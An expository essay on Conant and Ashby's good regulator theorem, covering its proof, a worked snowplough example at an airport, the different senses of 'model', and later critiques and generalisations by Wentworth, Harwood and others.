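# The good regulator theorem, and whether steering a system requires a model of it

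## Regulators, outcomes and four meanings of "model"

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove that whatever controls a system as well and as simply as possible must be a model of it. Engineers, biologists, philosophers and AI researchers still cite the result, some as a settled law and some as an overstatement. Several of them have since proved theorems in which a model is necessary, under other conditions and in other senses of "model". The Santa Fe Institute reprinted the paper among its foundational papers in complexity science. In *Requisite Complexity*, the essay written to accompany it, Crutchfield treats current research on complex systems as a revival of that period's cybernetics.

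Ross Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist who worked in British hospitals before moving to the University of Illinois around 1960. Roger Conant worked in the same university's Department of Information Engineering in Chicago, and the University of Illinois Archives list him among the people Ashby influenced.

Conant and Ashby had two reasons for wanting the result. First, by 1970 people were building models of the air traffic around New York, the hormones of the pregnant sheep and the flow of money between banking centres. They hoped the models would help, but a designer or a sponsor could still think them a waste of time. A proof that regulation requires a model would settle the question and tell the designer where to start. Second, many people had suggested that the brain might work by modelling its surroundings. If the brain regulates things for its owner's survival, and every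 good regulator is a model, then the brain must be a model too. Experimenters would then know what to look for, and Conant and Ashby hoped for a "theoretical neurology".

### A heated room

On a winter evening, a thermostat switches a heater on or off to keep the air in a room at about 20 °C, as the owner wants. The *outcome* is the resulting temperature, say a quarter of an hour later. The *regulator* is whatever chooses actions to keep the outcome where somebody wants it, in this case the thermostat. The *regulated system* is the thing whose behaviour, together with the regulator's action, determines the outcome. Here it is the room, including its walls, windows and present warmth. A *disturbance* is an outside influence, such as a frost or an open window, that would push the outcome away from the wanted one. The *policy* is the rule that gives the regulator's action for each possible observation,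 for example "heat below 20 °C, otherwise do not".

The outcome depends on both the thermostat and the room, since the same burst of heating warms a sealed room but barely helps a draughty one. Conant and Ashby therefore write the outcome as z = ψ(r, s), where r is the regulator's action and s is the state of the regulated system. These terms apply to many kinds of system. In their airport example, the control tower is the regulator, the aircraft with their positions and remaining fuel are the regulated system, and snow or a mechanical emergency is the disturbance.

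### Outcome entropy

One way to judge a regulator is to ask whether the outcome stays inside a set of acceptable ones. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, do this, with a thermostat that has to keep the room between 19 and 25 °C. Another is to measure the typical size of the deviation. Conant and Ashby preferred a measure that also works where an observer can sort outcomes into kinds but cannot put them on a scale, as with the species of fish that come up in a trawl. They used entropy, which Claude Shannon had introduced in 1948 in his theory of communication:

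H(Z) = − Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The sum runs over all the outcomes z, and p(z) is the probability of each. Using logarithms to base 2 gives the entropy in bits. For a fair coin, each side contributes 0.5 × 1, so the entropy is 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, it is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or 0.469 bits. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. Shifting probability from a less common outcome to a more common one always lowers the entropy, and the 1970 proof uses this fact.

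*Outcome entropy* is this quantity calculated for whatever the regulator is meant to control. If a room is too cold a third of the time, comfortable a third of the time and too hot a third of the time, its outcome entropy is 1.585 bits. A thermostat that keeps it comfortable nine-tenths of the time, with the rest split evenly between too cold and too hot, reduces that to 0.569 bits. Entropy measures only steadiness, so a room that stays at 5 °C all winter has an outcome entropy of zero.

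### Acting on the cause or on the error

An ordinary thermostat does nothing about an open window until the air has begun to cool. It uses *error feedback*, which means it acts on the measured gap between the actual and the wanted outcome. Conant and Ashby call this error control and contrast it with cause control, in which the regulator gets its information from the disturbance itself. A sensor on the window frame that started the heater as soon as the window opened would be cause control.

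Their example is a cow in a cold wind. The cow's brain has a centre that makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. Yet when ice-cold air blows past the animal, the temperature recorded by a sensitive instrument in its brain rises without falling first. Nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body responds before any error in blood temperature arises, leaving the error-controlled reflex only as a reserve.

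Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) argues that error control can never be perfect. An error-controlled regulator gets information about a disturbance only through the outcome. The steadier it holds the outcome, the less information it gets, and if the outcome never moved, it would have nothing to act on. Some outcome entropy must therefore remain. Ashby did not think this fatal, because small errors supply the information that prevents large ones. Engineers can also use integral control to remove a constant error entirely, given time. By 1970 he and Conant were harsher and called error control "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method". The rest of their paper deals with cause control, though they add that much of the argument also holds for error control. Thermostats are often used to illustrate the theorem, but they are a slightly awkward example because they use error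 control.

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, both kinds of regulator also need enough distinct responses to hold the outcome steady. Suppose there are nine possible disturbances, each leading to a different outcome under any one fixed response. A regulator with three responses can then reduce the nine outcomes to three at best.

In the entropy version of the law, outcome entropy cannot fall below H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R). Here H(D) is the entropy of the disturbances, H(R) is the entropy of the responses, and H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known. A regulator does best when H(R|D) is zero, which means it always gives the same response to the same disturbance. Conant and Ashby's theorem, published fourteen years later, has much the same form.

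The condition about fixed responses matters because some surroundings absorb disturbances without the regulator's help. Thick walls keep out a short frost whatever the heater does. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online cybernetics reference work Principia Cybernetica, gives the example of a bacterium that can only make its random movements more or less frequent. These two actions are usually enough for it to find food and avoid poison in quite complicated surroundings.

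### A map and its territory

Two things are *isomorphic* if their parts match one to one and the relations between parts are preserved. Ashby's example is an accurate map. If three towns form an equilateral triangle on the ground, so do their dots on the map. A *homomorphism* is looser because many parts of the original can correspond to one part of the copy. A map of a country may show a city of a million people as a single dot and still show correctly which cities lie north of which. Ashby described the two things as looking alike to an observer who cannot distinguish all the parts of the more complex one.

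A simplification of something that changes over time must also preserve how it changes. Suppose somebody records the room only as cold, mild or warm. The record is a homomorphism of the room if the present label and the heater's setting always determine the next label. In symbols, h(δ(s, a)) = δ′(h(s), a), where δ takes the room from one state to the next under heater setting a, h replaces a state by its label, and δ′ does for labels what δ does for states. Moving the room forward a step and then labelling it gives the same result as labelling it first and then moving the label forward. If a mild room with the heater off sometimes turns cold and sometimes stays mild, the record is not a homomorphism, because the labels omit something that affects what the room does next.

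Conant and Ashby hoped that isomorphism would give them a firm definition of "model", but admitted that it did not. A table-top replica of Chartres cathedral is a model, and presumably so are a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights and an underground railway map on which only the connections are right. They found no natural boundary between models and other things. They also found about as many definitions of isomorphism as of model, and conceded that an author might seem free to assert nearly anything and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". They still thought they had found one case that deserved a theorem.

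### Four senses of the word

Their case is the *mapping model*, in which the regulator's action is a fixed function of the system's state, r = h(s). The heated room's thermostat qualifies if it does the same thing whenever the room is in the same state, and it does not have to predict anything. Many real thermostats don't qualify, because they switch the heater on at, say, 19 °C and off at 21 °C to reduce wear on the boiler, so at 20 °C the heater may be on or off. They do qualify if the room's recent history is counted as part of its state.

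Control engineers usually use "model" to mean a *dynamical copy*, a part of the controller that changes over time as the source of the disturbance does. *Asymptotic tracking by funnel control with internal models* (2023) quotes their slogan that a good regulator "must incorporate a model of the outside world", which sounds almost like Conant and Ashby's title. But the controller copies the source of the disturbance, not the room. *Adaptation and regulation with signal detection implies internal model* gives the principle in rough form: a system that adapts to a class of disturbances must contain a subsystem able to generate every disturbance in the class. If the weather outside warms and cools over 24 hours, the thermostat would need a component with its own 24-hour rhythm that continued even while the measured error was zero, and a plain on-off switch has no such component.

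A *predictive model* gives, for each state s and each action a the regulator could take in it, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that state s′ follows. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an approximation of these probabilities within a stated error. The paper distinguishes this from a representation of the present state, so a thermometer reading does not count. An ordinary thermostat has no predictive model. It would need the equivalent of a table giving the probabilities that a room at 18 °C will reach 19 °C or stay at 18 °C after a quarter of an hour of heating, and likewise for every other temperature and for leaving the heater off.

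An *attributed model* is a set of beliefs that an observer can consistently ascribe to a regulator, whatever is inside it. In the version that Virgo and colleagues use, the observer pairs each internal state of the regulator with a set of states that the surroundings might be in, and calls that set the regulator's belief. The pairing is consistent if, after any action and new sensor reading, the set paired with the regulator's new internal state includes every state that could have followed from the old set, given that action and reading. A thermostat that keeps the room between 19 and 25 °C needs no extra part to have an attributed model. The observer can read its switch positions as beliefs that the temperature is somewhere in that range, and those beliefs will always be true. Virgo and colleagues describe this as *having* a model, in contrast to Conant and Ashby's regulator, which *is*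 one because it behaves like a coarse version of the system.

Much of the dispute over the theorem depends on which of these meanings an author has in mind, and authors often do not say. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the view that minds are computers, paraphrases the theorem as the claim that a good regulator must *contain* a model, and adds that a thermostat contains one "in the relevant sense". In Conant and Ashby's sense, the model is the thermostat's behaviour as a whole, not a separate part inside it. Almost no thermostat on sale contains a model in the predictive sense. Usage also varies in AI, where people apply the term "world model" to predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026).

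The loose use of "model" is a problem because a proof that uses one sense of the word does not carry over to another. The theorem is about mappings, so it gives no reason to expect a table of predictions inside a brain or a central bank, and a machine that works without such a table does not refute it.

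## Conant and Ashby's theorem and its proof

Conant and Ashby's proof is correct and takes less than a page. It applies only to the mapping model and depends on a narrow meaning of "simplest" that their title leaves out.

### The set-up

Conant and Ashby started from a general scheme of regulation in Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), which they illustrated with a hunter firing at a pheasant. The disturbances are the angle the bird comes from, any awkwardness in the hunter's stance, and variations in wind and light. S stands for the motion of the bird and the gun, R for the relevant events inside the hunter's brain, and Z for all the possible outcomes. The hunter is a good regulator if every disturbance leads to an outcome in which the shot hits the bird.

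The theorem uses a simpler version. Conant and Ashby put outcome entropy in place of the list of good outcomes, so an *optimal* regulator is one for which H(Z) is as low as it can be. They also left the disturbances out of the proof and let the regulator respond directly to the state of the system. That leaves four ingredients:

- a set S of system states, each with a fixed probability p(s);
- a set R of actions open to the regulator;
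- a set Z of outcomes, and a map ψ that gives exactly one outcome, z = ψ(r, s), for each action and state together;
- the regulator itself, described by p(R|S), which is the probability of each action in each state.

A regulator of this kind may act at random, for example by taking one action 70% of the time and another 30% of the time in the same state. The designer can change only p(R|S), since p(S) and ψ are facts about the world. These three determine how often each outcome occurs, and hence H(Z). As *On Conant and Ashby's "Good Regulator Theorem"* (2021) observes, this is a single-step decision problem in which a state occurs, the regulator acts, and an outcome follows.

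Conant and Ashby wrote, "The simplest optimal regulator R of a reguland S produces events R which are ..." h: S → R. "Reguland" is their word for the regulated system. In other words, many regulators may achieve the lowest possible outcome entropy, and the simplest of them always do the same thing in the same state. "Simplest" means only that the regulator avoids unnecessary randomness, so a deterministic policy with a thousand exceptions still counts as simple.

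### Snowploughs at an airport

Suppose, for example, that an airport decides each morning whether to send out its snowploughs (r1) or keep them in (r2). On half of all mornings there is moderate snow, and flights leave on time only if the ploughs go out. On the other mornings the ploughs make no difference, because flights leave on time if the sky is clear and late if there is a blizzard.

| State | Probability | Outcome under r1 | Outcome under r2 |
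|---|---|---|---|
| s1, moderate snow | 0.5 | z1, on time | z2, late |
| s2, clear sky | 0.3 | z1, on time | z1, on time |
| s3, blizzard | 0.2 | z2, late | z2, late |

If the airport ploughs whenever there is moderate snow, flights leave on time on 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 of mornings. The next table gives the outcome entropy for this policy and two others. Its last column gives the entropy if the climate worsens, so that blizzards have probability 0.3 and clear skies 0.2.

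| Action in moderate snow | p(z1) | p(z2) | H(Z), bits | H(Z) in the worse climate, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always r1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.722 | 0.881 |
| always r2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.722 |
| coin toss | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

At first, the best regulator sends the ploughs out in moderate snow. In the worse climate it keeps them in, even though ploughing would make more flights punctual, because being late on 80% of mornings without ploughing is more predictable than being on time on 70% with it.

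On mornings with moderate snow, either action makes the outcome certain, so both give an entropy of zero when those mornings are taken alone. The choice therefore depends on the clear mornings and the blizzards, even though the airport cannot affect punctuality on any of them. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* contrasts this with maximising expected utility, where a regulator can pick the best action for each situation separately. A regulator minimising entropy cannot do this, because several low-entropy distributions can mix into a high-entropy one.

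The airport has eight deterministic policies, since it can choose either of two actions in each of three states. The four that send the ploughs out in moderate snow all give 0.722 bits in the original climate. One of these is "always r1", which sends the ploughs out whatever the weather, so the airport can be an optimal regulator without observing the weather. "Always r1" is still a mapping from S to R, although a constant one, so it counts as a model in Conant and Ashby's sense. Cases like this are one reason people object that the theorem establishes little about models.

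In other systems the mapping has to preserve much more information about the system's state. Suppose the pheasant can fly along three paths, and each path requires a different one of the hunter's three aims. A hunter who never misses must then use all three aims, and an observer who saw only the aim could work out the path. *On Conant and Ashby's "Good Regulator Theorem"* takes the main content of the theorem to be that a regulator must respond differently to two states if they need different actions to reach the same final state. The note also calls this "almost trivial".

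### The proof

The argument rests on one property of entropy. Take two outcomes with probabilities a and b, where a is at least as large as b, and move a small amount δ of probability from the rarer outcome to the commoner one. Only two terms of the entropy formula change, and the rate of change of H is

log₂((b − δ) / (a + δ))

This is negative because b − δ is smaller than a + δ. The entropy therefore falls continuously as the two probabilities move further apart. Shannon's *Mathematical Theory of Communication* lists the equivalent property that any change bringing the probabilities closer to equality raises the entropy.

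Conant and Ashby then prove a lemma that under an optimal regulator, each system state leads to only one outcome. The regulator may still take several different actions in that state, as long as they all lead to the same outcome.

Suppose the lemma were false. Some optimal regulator would then sometimes take r1 and sometimes r2 in a state s, with r1 leading to z1 and r2 to a different outcome, z2. The designer could make r1 slightly more likely in s and r2 slightly less likely, or the reverse, without changing the regulator's behaviour in any other state. This would only move a little probability between z1 and z2. If the designer moves it towards whichever outcome is more common overall, or in either direction if they are equally common, the two probabilities become more unequal and H(Z) falls. But an optimal regulator already has the lowest possible H(Z), so no such regulator can exist.

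The coin-tossing airport illustrates the lemma. Its flights leave on time on 55% of mornings and late on 45%, so ploughing slightly more often in moderate snow lowers the entropy, and ploughing every time lowers it to 0.722 bits.

The argument shows that such a mixture is never best, but following it does not always lead to the best policy. Suppose the airport ploughs on only three in ten of the mornings with moderate snow. Flights are then late on 0.55 of all mornings, and small steps towards the more common outcome end at never ploughing in moderate snow, with an entropy of 0.881 bits. Moving from there in small steps to the better policy, always ploughing in moderate snow, would first raise the entropy to a full bit. A designer therefore has to compare these two policies directly.

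The lemma still permits randomness that does not affect the outcome. On clear mornings, the airport could toss a coin to decide whether to send out the ploughs, and the flights would leave on time either way. Conant and Ashby remove this randomness by choosing, for each state, one of the actions the regulator already uses and giving it a probability of 1 and the others 0. The outcomes do not change, so H(Z) stays at its minimum. Every probability in p(R|S) is now one or zero, so each state has exactly one action, and this defines a mapping h from S to R.

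### How much the assumptions matter

Conant and Ashby assumed that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes, p(Z). This is often untrue. For example, a hunter who always hits and one who always misses both have an outcome entropy of zero. Conant and Ashby wrote that allowing for such cases would "merely complicate this proof without affecting it in any essential way", and they were right, because the lemma derives a contradiction from a single optimal regulator without comparing it with any other.

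*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* drops the assumption and gives a proof that makes this clearer. Suppose a regulator in some state takes action a with probability q and action b otherwise. Let Q_a be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always took a in that state, and Q_b the distribution if it always took b. The actual distribution is then a mixture:

P(Z) = q Q_a + (1 − q) Q_b

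Entropy is concave, so the entropy of a mixture is greater than the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, unless the parts are identical, in which case the two are equal. So if a and b lead to different distributions, at least one of the two policies without the randomness gives lower entropy than the mixture. For the coin-tossing airport, the average of 0.722 and 0.881 is 0.802 bits, well below the mixture's 0.993. This proof also works if the same action in the same state can have different outcomes by chance, which the 1970 version excluded.

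A more serious restriction is that the 1970 regulator has perfect information about the system. The original proof does not apply if, for example, the state is a string of ten bits and the regulator sees only the first five. The later proof covers this case too. Suppose the airport must decide the night before, from a forecast. Its best policy then depends only on the probabilities of the three kinds of weather given that forecast. If two forecasts imply the same probabilities, the airport should do the same thing after both, because any difference in its response would either raise the entropy or serve no purpose.

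John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) had already proved the equivalent result for a regulator that maximises expected utility, but Wentworth was unsure whether it held for entropy. In both versions the regulator behaves as if it had worked out the probabilities of the system's states and then acted on them, but neither proof shows that it does so internally.

### Conant and Ashby's comments on the theorem

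Conant and Ashby acknowledged that a regulator can be optimal without being a model. For example, an airport that always ploughs in moderate snow but tosses a coin on clear mornings still achieves 0.722 bits, even though the weather doesn't fully determine its action. They replied that optimal regulators that are not models "are all unnecessarily complex". The "must" in their title therefore applies only to regulators that are both optimal and free of needless randomness.

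They also pointed out that a designer seeking the best regulator need only consider mappings. The airport has infinitely many random policies but only eight without randomness, and one of those eight must be optimal. The number of mappings grows quickly, however, and with ten states and four actions there are 4¹⁰, or about a million.

The resemblance between regulator and system is closer if both respond to the same input. The cow in the cold wind is an example, since the wind chills the animal's body and also stimulates the nerves in its skin. For each disturbance i, let σ(i) be the state into which it puts the system, and ρ(i) the action that the regulator takes. Conant and Ashby's result is then

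ρ(i) = h(σ(i)) for every i

The regulator here detects the disturbance and may never observe the system's state, but anyone who knew the state could work out the regulator's action. If a mild gale and an icy breeze would chill the body in the same way, the cow should produce the same extra heat in both. Conant and Ashby considered this a stronger kind of modelling, in which the regulator is a homomorphism or isomorphism of the system. Without a shared input, the regulator merely translates the system's states into actions.

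Wentworth thinks Conant and Ashby had this version in mind, and shows that the proof still works if the regulator's observations are enough to determine the system's state. This is the strongest reading of the 1970 result. A regulator that receives the state directly could satisfy the theorem by passing it on unchanged, and it would be odd to call that modelling. A regulator that receives only the disturbance has to respond in the same way to all disturbances that have the same effect on the system, however different they look. In this version, "simplest" also has to exclude needless variation that isn't random. For example, if the gale and the breeze put the cow's body in the same state, and two responses would work equally well, a cow that used a different response for each wind would be needlessly complex.

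Conant and Ashby believed that the theorem applied equally well to error control. In the discussion of *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, one reader objects that an ordinary thermostat is outside the theorem's scope because it measures the outcome. The author replies that one can treat the thermostat as a chain of single steps, each with a new temperature and a new controller setting. The reader answers that heating a room is a continuous process in which cause and effect run in a circle, and that dividing it into steps only hides the circle.

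If the probabilities p(S) change slowly, the theorem holds over any period in which they are nearly constant, and the mapping changes from one period to the next. Conant and Ashby concluded that a changing system needs a changing model. At the airport, the worse climate reverses the best action in moderate snow even though the ploughs clear the runways as well as before, so the best mapping depends on how often each state occurs as well as on what the actions do.

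### Conclusions for designers and for the brain

Conant and Ashby said the theorem changed the status of model-making "from optional to compulsory". They argued that anybody who has built a successful regulator must also have built a sufficiently similar model, either deliberately or by gradually improving the regulator. A designer might therefore arrive at the right mapping by trial and error. The airport could try each of its eight policies for a winter and keep the steadiest, without ever drawing up a model of its traffic. The proof describes the finished regulator and gives no method for finding it. In replies to readers of *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, its author also says that these theorems are about optimal behaviour, not how a regulator learns it.

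Conant and Ashby drew a bolder conclusion, that the brain "must" model its environment and that researchers could go on to measure how efficiently it does so. They wrote that people had studied the brain for centuries on the assumption that whatever it does is right, because it is the organ of thinking. People had thought of the heart in the same way two hundred years earlier, but hydraulic engineers had since learned enough about pumps to know what a heart ought to do and to measure how efficiently it did it. Conant and Ashby thought the theory of regulation could now provide a similar standard for the brain.

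Their abstract is more careful in limiting the claim to a brain that keeps its owner alive both successfully and efficiently. This limit matters because the proof covers only regulators that reach the minimum outcome entropy exactly. Suppose the airport, in its original climate, ploughs on 95% of mornings with moderate snow and forgets at random on the rest. Its outcome entropy is 0.769 bits, less than 0.05 bits above the minimum, but its action is no longer a fixed function of the weather. A brain that is very good at keeping its owner alive could fail to meet the theorem's conditions in the same way. The abstract also goes beyond the proof, which does not involve learning, by claiming that the brain must form its models "in learning".

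Daniel Scholten, who wrote a primer on the theorem, titled another of his reports on it *Every Good Key Must Be a Model of the Lock It Opens*. The comparison fits the case in which every state needs its own action. The cuts in a key match the pins in its lock, so a locksmith with only the key could work out how the pins are arranged, but nothing else about the lock, such as what would happen if somebody tried a different key. "Always r1" is like a master key that opens every lock in a building, because a locksmith cannot tell from the master key which door its owner is standing at.

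## The objection that the theorem says little about models

Most people who have worked through the 1970 proof accept it but object to the paper's title. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth calls the title and summary perhaps the most misleading on any mathematics paper. Making a model usually means reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them, and Wentworth thinks Conant and Ashby's claim is "simply false" in that sense.

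The mathematician John Baez had also found the paper hard to follow. In a January 2016 post on the blog Azimuth, which a reader quotes under Wentworth's article, he complained that Conant and Ashby use basic notation in unusual ways and never clearly state their hypotheses and conclusion, and he offered a guess at the core of the theorem instead. The complaint is fair, since Conant and Ashby announce "very broad conditions" and leave readers to work them out from the proof, but it does not affect the proof itself.

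The reader who quoted Baez counted 1,317 citations of the paper and suspected that many people trust the title because so many others cite it. Alfred Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* puts the count at over 1,700 by late 2024. Some authors still take the title at face value. *From Maps to Metabolism*, for example, fully accepts that regulation requires internal models and disputes only what follows about consciousness. Ruffini (2025), however, repeats in *The Algorithmic Regulator* the criticism that the 1970 paper defines "model" and "goodness" loosely. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) sets the theorem aside because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

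### "Every", "isomorphic" and "simple"

The word "every" in the title is wrong, because some optimal regulators contain needless randomness. Virgo and colleagues point this out, and Conant and Ashby concede it. The exception is harmless for a designer, who can fix one action for each state without making the regulator worse. It matters more for the claim about the brain, because natural selection does not tend to remove randomness that does an animal no harm. Even a brain that regulated perfectly might therefore not be a mapping from states to actions.

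The abstract contains a second overstatement, that the regulator "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated", and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* reports the theorem in those terms. But the proof establishes only a mapping from states to actions, which can send many states to the same action. An airport that can either send out its snowploughs or keep them in has two actions, so its behaviour cannot be isomorphic to weather with three states.

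The abstract also describes the regulator as "maximally both successful and simple", which suggests a machine with no superfluous parts, although the proof requires only that it avoid needless randomness. A stricter standard of simplicity would not justify the title. In the original climate, the airport's simplest optimal rule, in the everyday sense of simple, is to plough every morning whatever the weather. Requiring more simplicity can therefore select the regulator that least resembles a model.

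### How much the action reveals

Harwood thinks it makes no sense to call a regulator a model if it does the same thing in every state. One way to see how much the theorem leaves open is to measure how much information the regulator's action carries about the state, which is H(R) − H(R|S). For a regulator that never acts at random, this equals H(R). The airport's weather has an entropy of 1.485 bits, and its four optimal deterministic policies differ widely:

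| When the ploughs go out | Outcome entropy, bits | Information about the weather, bits |
|---|---|---|
| every morning | 0.722 | 0 |
| moderate snow and clear sky | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| moderate snow and blizzards | 0.722 | 0.881 |
| moderate snow only | 0.722 | 1 |

All four policies count as models in Conant and Ashby's sense. Someone watching the ploughs could learn nothing about the weather under the first policy, but under the last they could tell whether there was moderate snow.

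Ashby's older law of requisite variety gives a better answer on this point. It applies where any fixed action would turn different disturbances into different outcomes, and it can be rearranged as

H(R) − H(R|D) ≥ H(D) − H(Z)

The left side is the information that the action carries about the disturbance. The right side is how much less uncertain the outcomes are than the disturbances. Each bit of uncertainty that the regulator removes therefore requires at least one bit of information about the disturbance. With nine equally likely disturbances, H(D) is 3.17 bits. If a regulator reduces them to three equally common outcomes, its actions must carry at least 1.585 bits about the disturbance, enough to tell three equal groups of disturbances apart. Unlike the 1970 theorem, the inequality also applies to mediocre regulators. It does not apply to the airport, because ploughing leads to the same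 outcome in moderate snow as under a clear sky.

Ruffini develops a related idea without probabilities for the disturbances. The world and the regulator are interacting computer programs, and the complexity of the record they produce is the length of the shortest program that could print it. Let Δ be the number of bits by which the regulator shortens that program, compared with a run with the regulator switched off. Let M be the number of bits that knowing the regulator saves in describing the world. If shorter programs are more probable to begin with, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the record, is at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ). If Δ is 100 and M is only 80, the factor 2^(M − Δ) is about one in a million, which makes such a pair improbable but not impossible. No general method exists for finding the shortest program. "Model" here means shared information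 of any kind, which need not include predictions.

Goker Erdogan's *On Conant and Ashby's "Good Regulator Theorem"* objects to the common use of the theorem as an argument for model-based methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards how to act. Model-based methods learn a predictive model, whereas model-free methods learn a good policy without one. But a model-free method also produces a mapping from states to actions, which is a "model" in the 1970 sense, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either kind. Erdogan relied on Scholten's primer and had not read the original paper, but the original supports the point, because Conant and Ashby describe the regulator's actions as "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping".

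The confusion affects arguments outside engineering. A reader of Wentworth's article recalls that Frith and Metzinger cited the theorem in an argument about social punishment. On their view, a person who tries to avoid punishment is trying to regulate society's behaviour, and must therefore internalise a model of society's preferences. At most, the theorem implies that the person's conduct depends in a fixed way on the state of society, which habit could produce. The reader still finds some form of the argument plausible, but on other grounds.

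### Steady outcomes and good ones

Entropy measures only how steady the outcomes are, so Scholten's imaginary thermostat that almost always brings a room to 350 °F (177 °C) meets Conant and Ashby's criterion. A reader of Wentworth's article gives the example of a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. If the regulator does nothing, the streets are reliably filthy, so the outcomes have lower entropy than if it tries to clear the rubbish and only sometimes succeeds.

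Conant and Ashby invited this objection by replacing the set of good outcomes with entropy, though they did so openly. Another reader defends them by taking "good regulator" to mean something good at keeping the outcome regular.

A better defence treats low entropy as one component of success. In the discussion of *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood compares two thermostats that both keep the average temperature at 25 °C. One lets the temperature vary between −25 and 75 °C, and the other keeps it in a narrow band. The narrow band is clearly better, and on this view somebody else can choose where to set it.

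That works for a heating system with a dial, because a system that holds a room steady at 40 °C can usually hold it at 25 °C too. The airport has no equivalent setting, so in the worse climate it can make more flights punctual only by abandoning the steadiest policy.

Erdogan proposes choosing a goal outcome and maximising its probability, and expects the theorem to still hold. It does, and the proof becomes easier. In each state the regulator takes an action that leads to the goal, if there is one, and otherwise its choice doesn't matter, so one action per state is always enough. With this change, the airport ploughs in moderate snow in both climates. The result is then just the familiar fact that someone who can see the state never needs to choose at random to make the best decision.

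Wentworth suggests keeping entropy as the measure and building the preference into the outcomes. Suppose somebody at the airport tosses ten coins on every late morning and records the results as part of the outcome, which adds ten bits of uncertainty for each late morning. In the worse climate, ploughing in moderate snow then gives 0.881 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.881 bits, and not ploughing gives 0.722 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.722 bits. The more punctual regulator now has the lower entropy, though the preference for punctual flights still comes from whoever decided to toss the coins. As Wentworth admits, the 1970 proof does not cover this construction, because it excludes chance in the outcomes, but Harwood's later proof does. Another reader noticed that the original entropy remains in the sum, so minimising the total is not quite the same as maximising expected utility, but the difference stops mattering with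 enough coins.

The two climates also show an error in Harwood's explainer, which originally said that changing the probabilities of the system's states would not change the optimal regulator. The airport's optimal regulator does change, and Conant and Ashby themselves wrote that the mapping changes as p(S) changes. The error is easy to make because the regulator in Harwood's example can reach one particular outcome from every state, and a policy that always does so has zero entropy whatever the probabilities. At the airport, no outcome can be reached on every kind of morning, so the best policy depends on how common each kind is. Harwood has since reworded the sentence to say, correctly, that the *properties* of a good regulator do not change.

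### Regulators that cannot see the whole state

Wentworth objects that Conant and Ashby never mention their switch from a regulator that receives information about the disturbance to one that responds directly to the system's state. They remark that the proof avoids all mention of the regulator's inputs, but present this as a sign of the proof's generality.

With Wentworth's first repair, an observation that determines the state, copying the input is no longer enough to qualify as a model. Wentworth also treats the harder case, in which the observation leaves some doubt. Let x be the observation and u(z) the value of outcome z. The expected value of a policy is

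Σₓ P(x) [ Σ u(z) P(z | r, s) P(r | x) P(s | x) ]

where the inner sum runs over all actions r, states s and outcomes z. The regulator chooses P(r | x), and can maximise the bracket separately for each observation. Apart from that choice, x enters the bracket only through P(s | x), the *posterior*, which is the probability of each state given the observation. Two observations with the same posterior therefore pose the same problem, and a regulator without needless variation responds to them in the same way.

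Suppose the airport has to decide the night before whether to plough, and its forecaster issues a warning before 80% of mornings with moderate snow, 10% of clear mornings and 50% of blizzards. In the original climate, a warning raises the probability of moderate snow from 0.5 to 0.75, and the absence of a warning lowers it to 0.21. If a punctual morning is worth £10,000 and ploughing costs £3,000, ploughing pays whenever the probability of moderate snow is above 0.3, so the airport should plough only after a warning.

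The posterior version is closer to what people mean by modelling, because the regulator must treat different pieces of evidence alike when they support the same conclusion. But the night crew could follow a card on the wall that tells them to plough after a warning, without anyone calculating a probability. Their action would also reveal only whether the posterior probability of moderate snow was above or below 0.3. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* concludes more generally that a model of the outcomes is sufficient for the best choice but more than the regulator needs, because knowing the expected utility of each policy is enough.

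A regulator that minimises entropy cannot deal with each observation separately in this way. If the outcome at the airport is just whether flights are punctual, ploughing only after warnings gives an entropy of 0.881 bits, while ploughing every morning gives 0.722 bits. The airport therefore minimises entropy by ignoring the forecast.

Harwood's generalisation shows that the posterior version holds for entropy all the same, by applying the concavity argument to pairs of observations. Take two observations, x₁ and x₂, that have the same posterior and occur with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Suppose the regulator takes action a after x₁ and b after x₂, and let A and B be the distributions of outcomes that these actions produce. Together the two observations contribute

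p₁A + p₂B

to the overall distribution. Taking a after both would contribute (p₁ + p₂)A, and taking b after both would contribute (p₁ + p₂)B. The actual distribution is a weighted average of the distributions under those two simpler policies. If A and B differ, at least one of the simpler policies must have lower entropy, so the original regulator was not optimal. If A and B are the same, the difference in response serves no purpose, and Harwood excludes it as unnecessary complexity.

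The proof still covers only a single decision. When a reader asked for a practical system it applies to, Harwood called the setup a toy model and doubted that any practical example would meet all of the reader's objections. Harwood is interested in what optimisation implies about agents, and expects the theorem to be of little use for most practical control problems.

### What survives

The defensible part of the theorem constrains which situations an optimal regulator must treat differently and which it can treat alike. A designer can apply this before building anything by listing the situations that need different actions and checking that the sensors can distinguish them.

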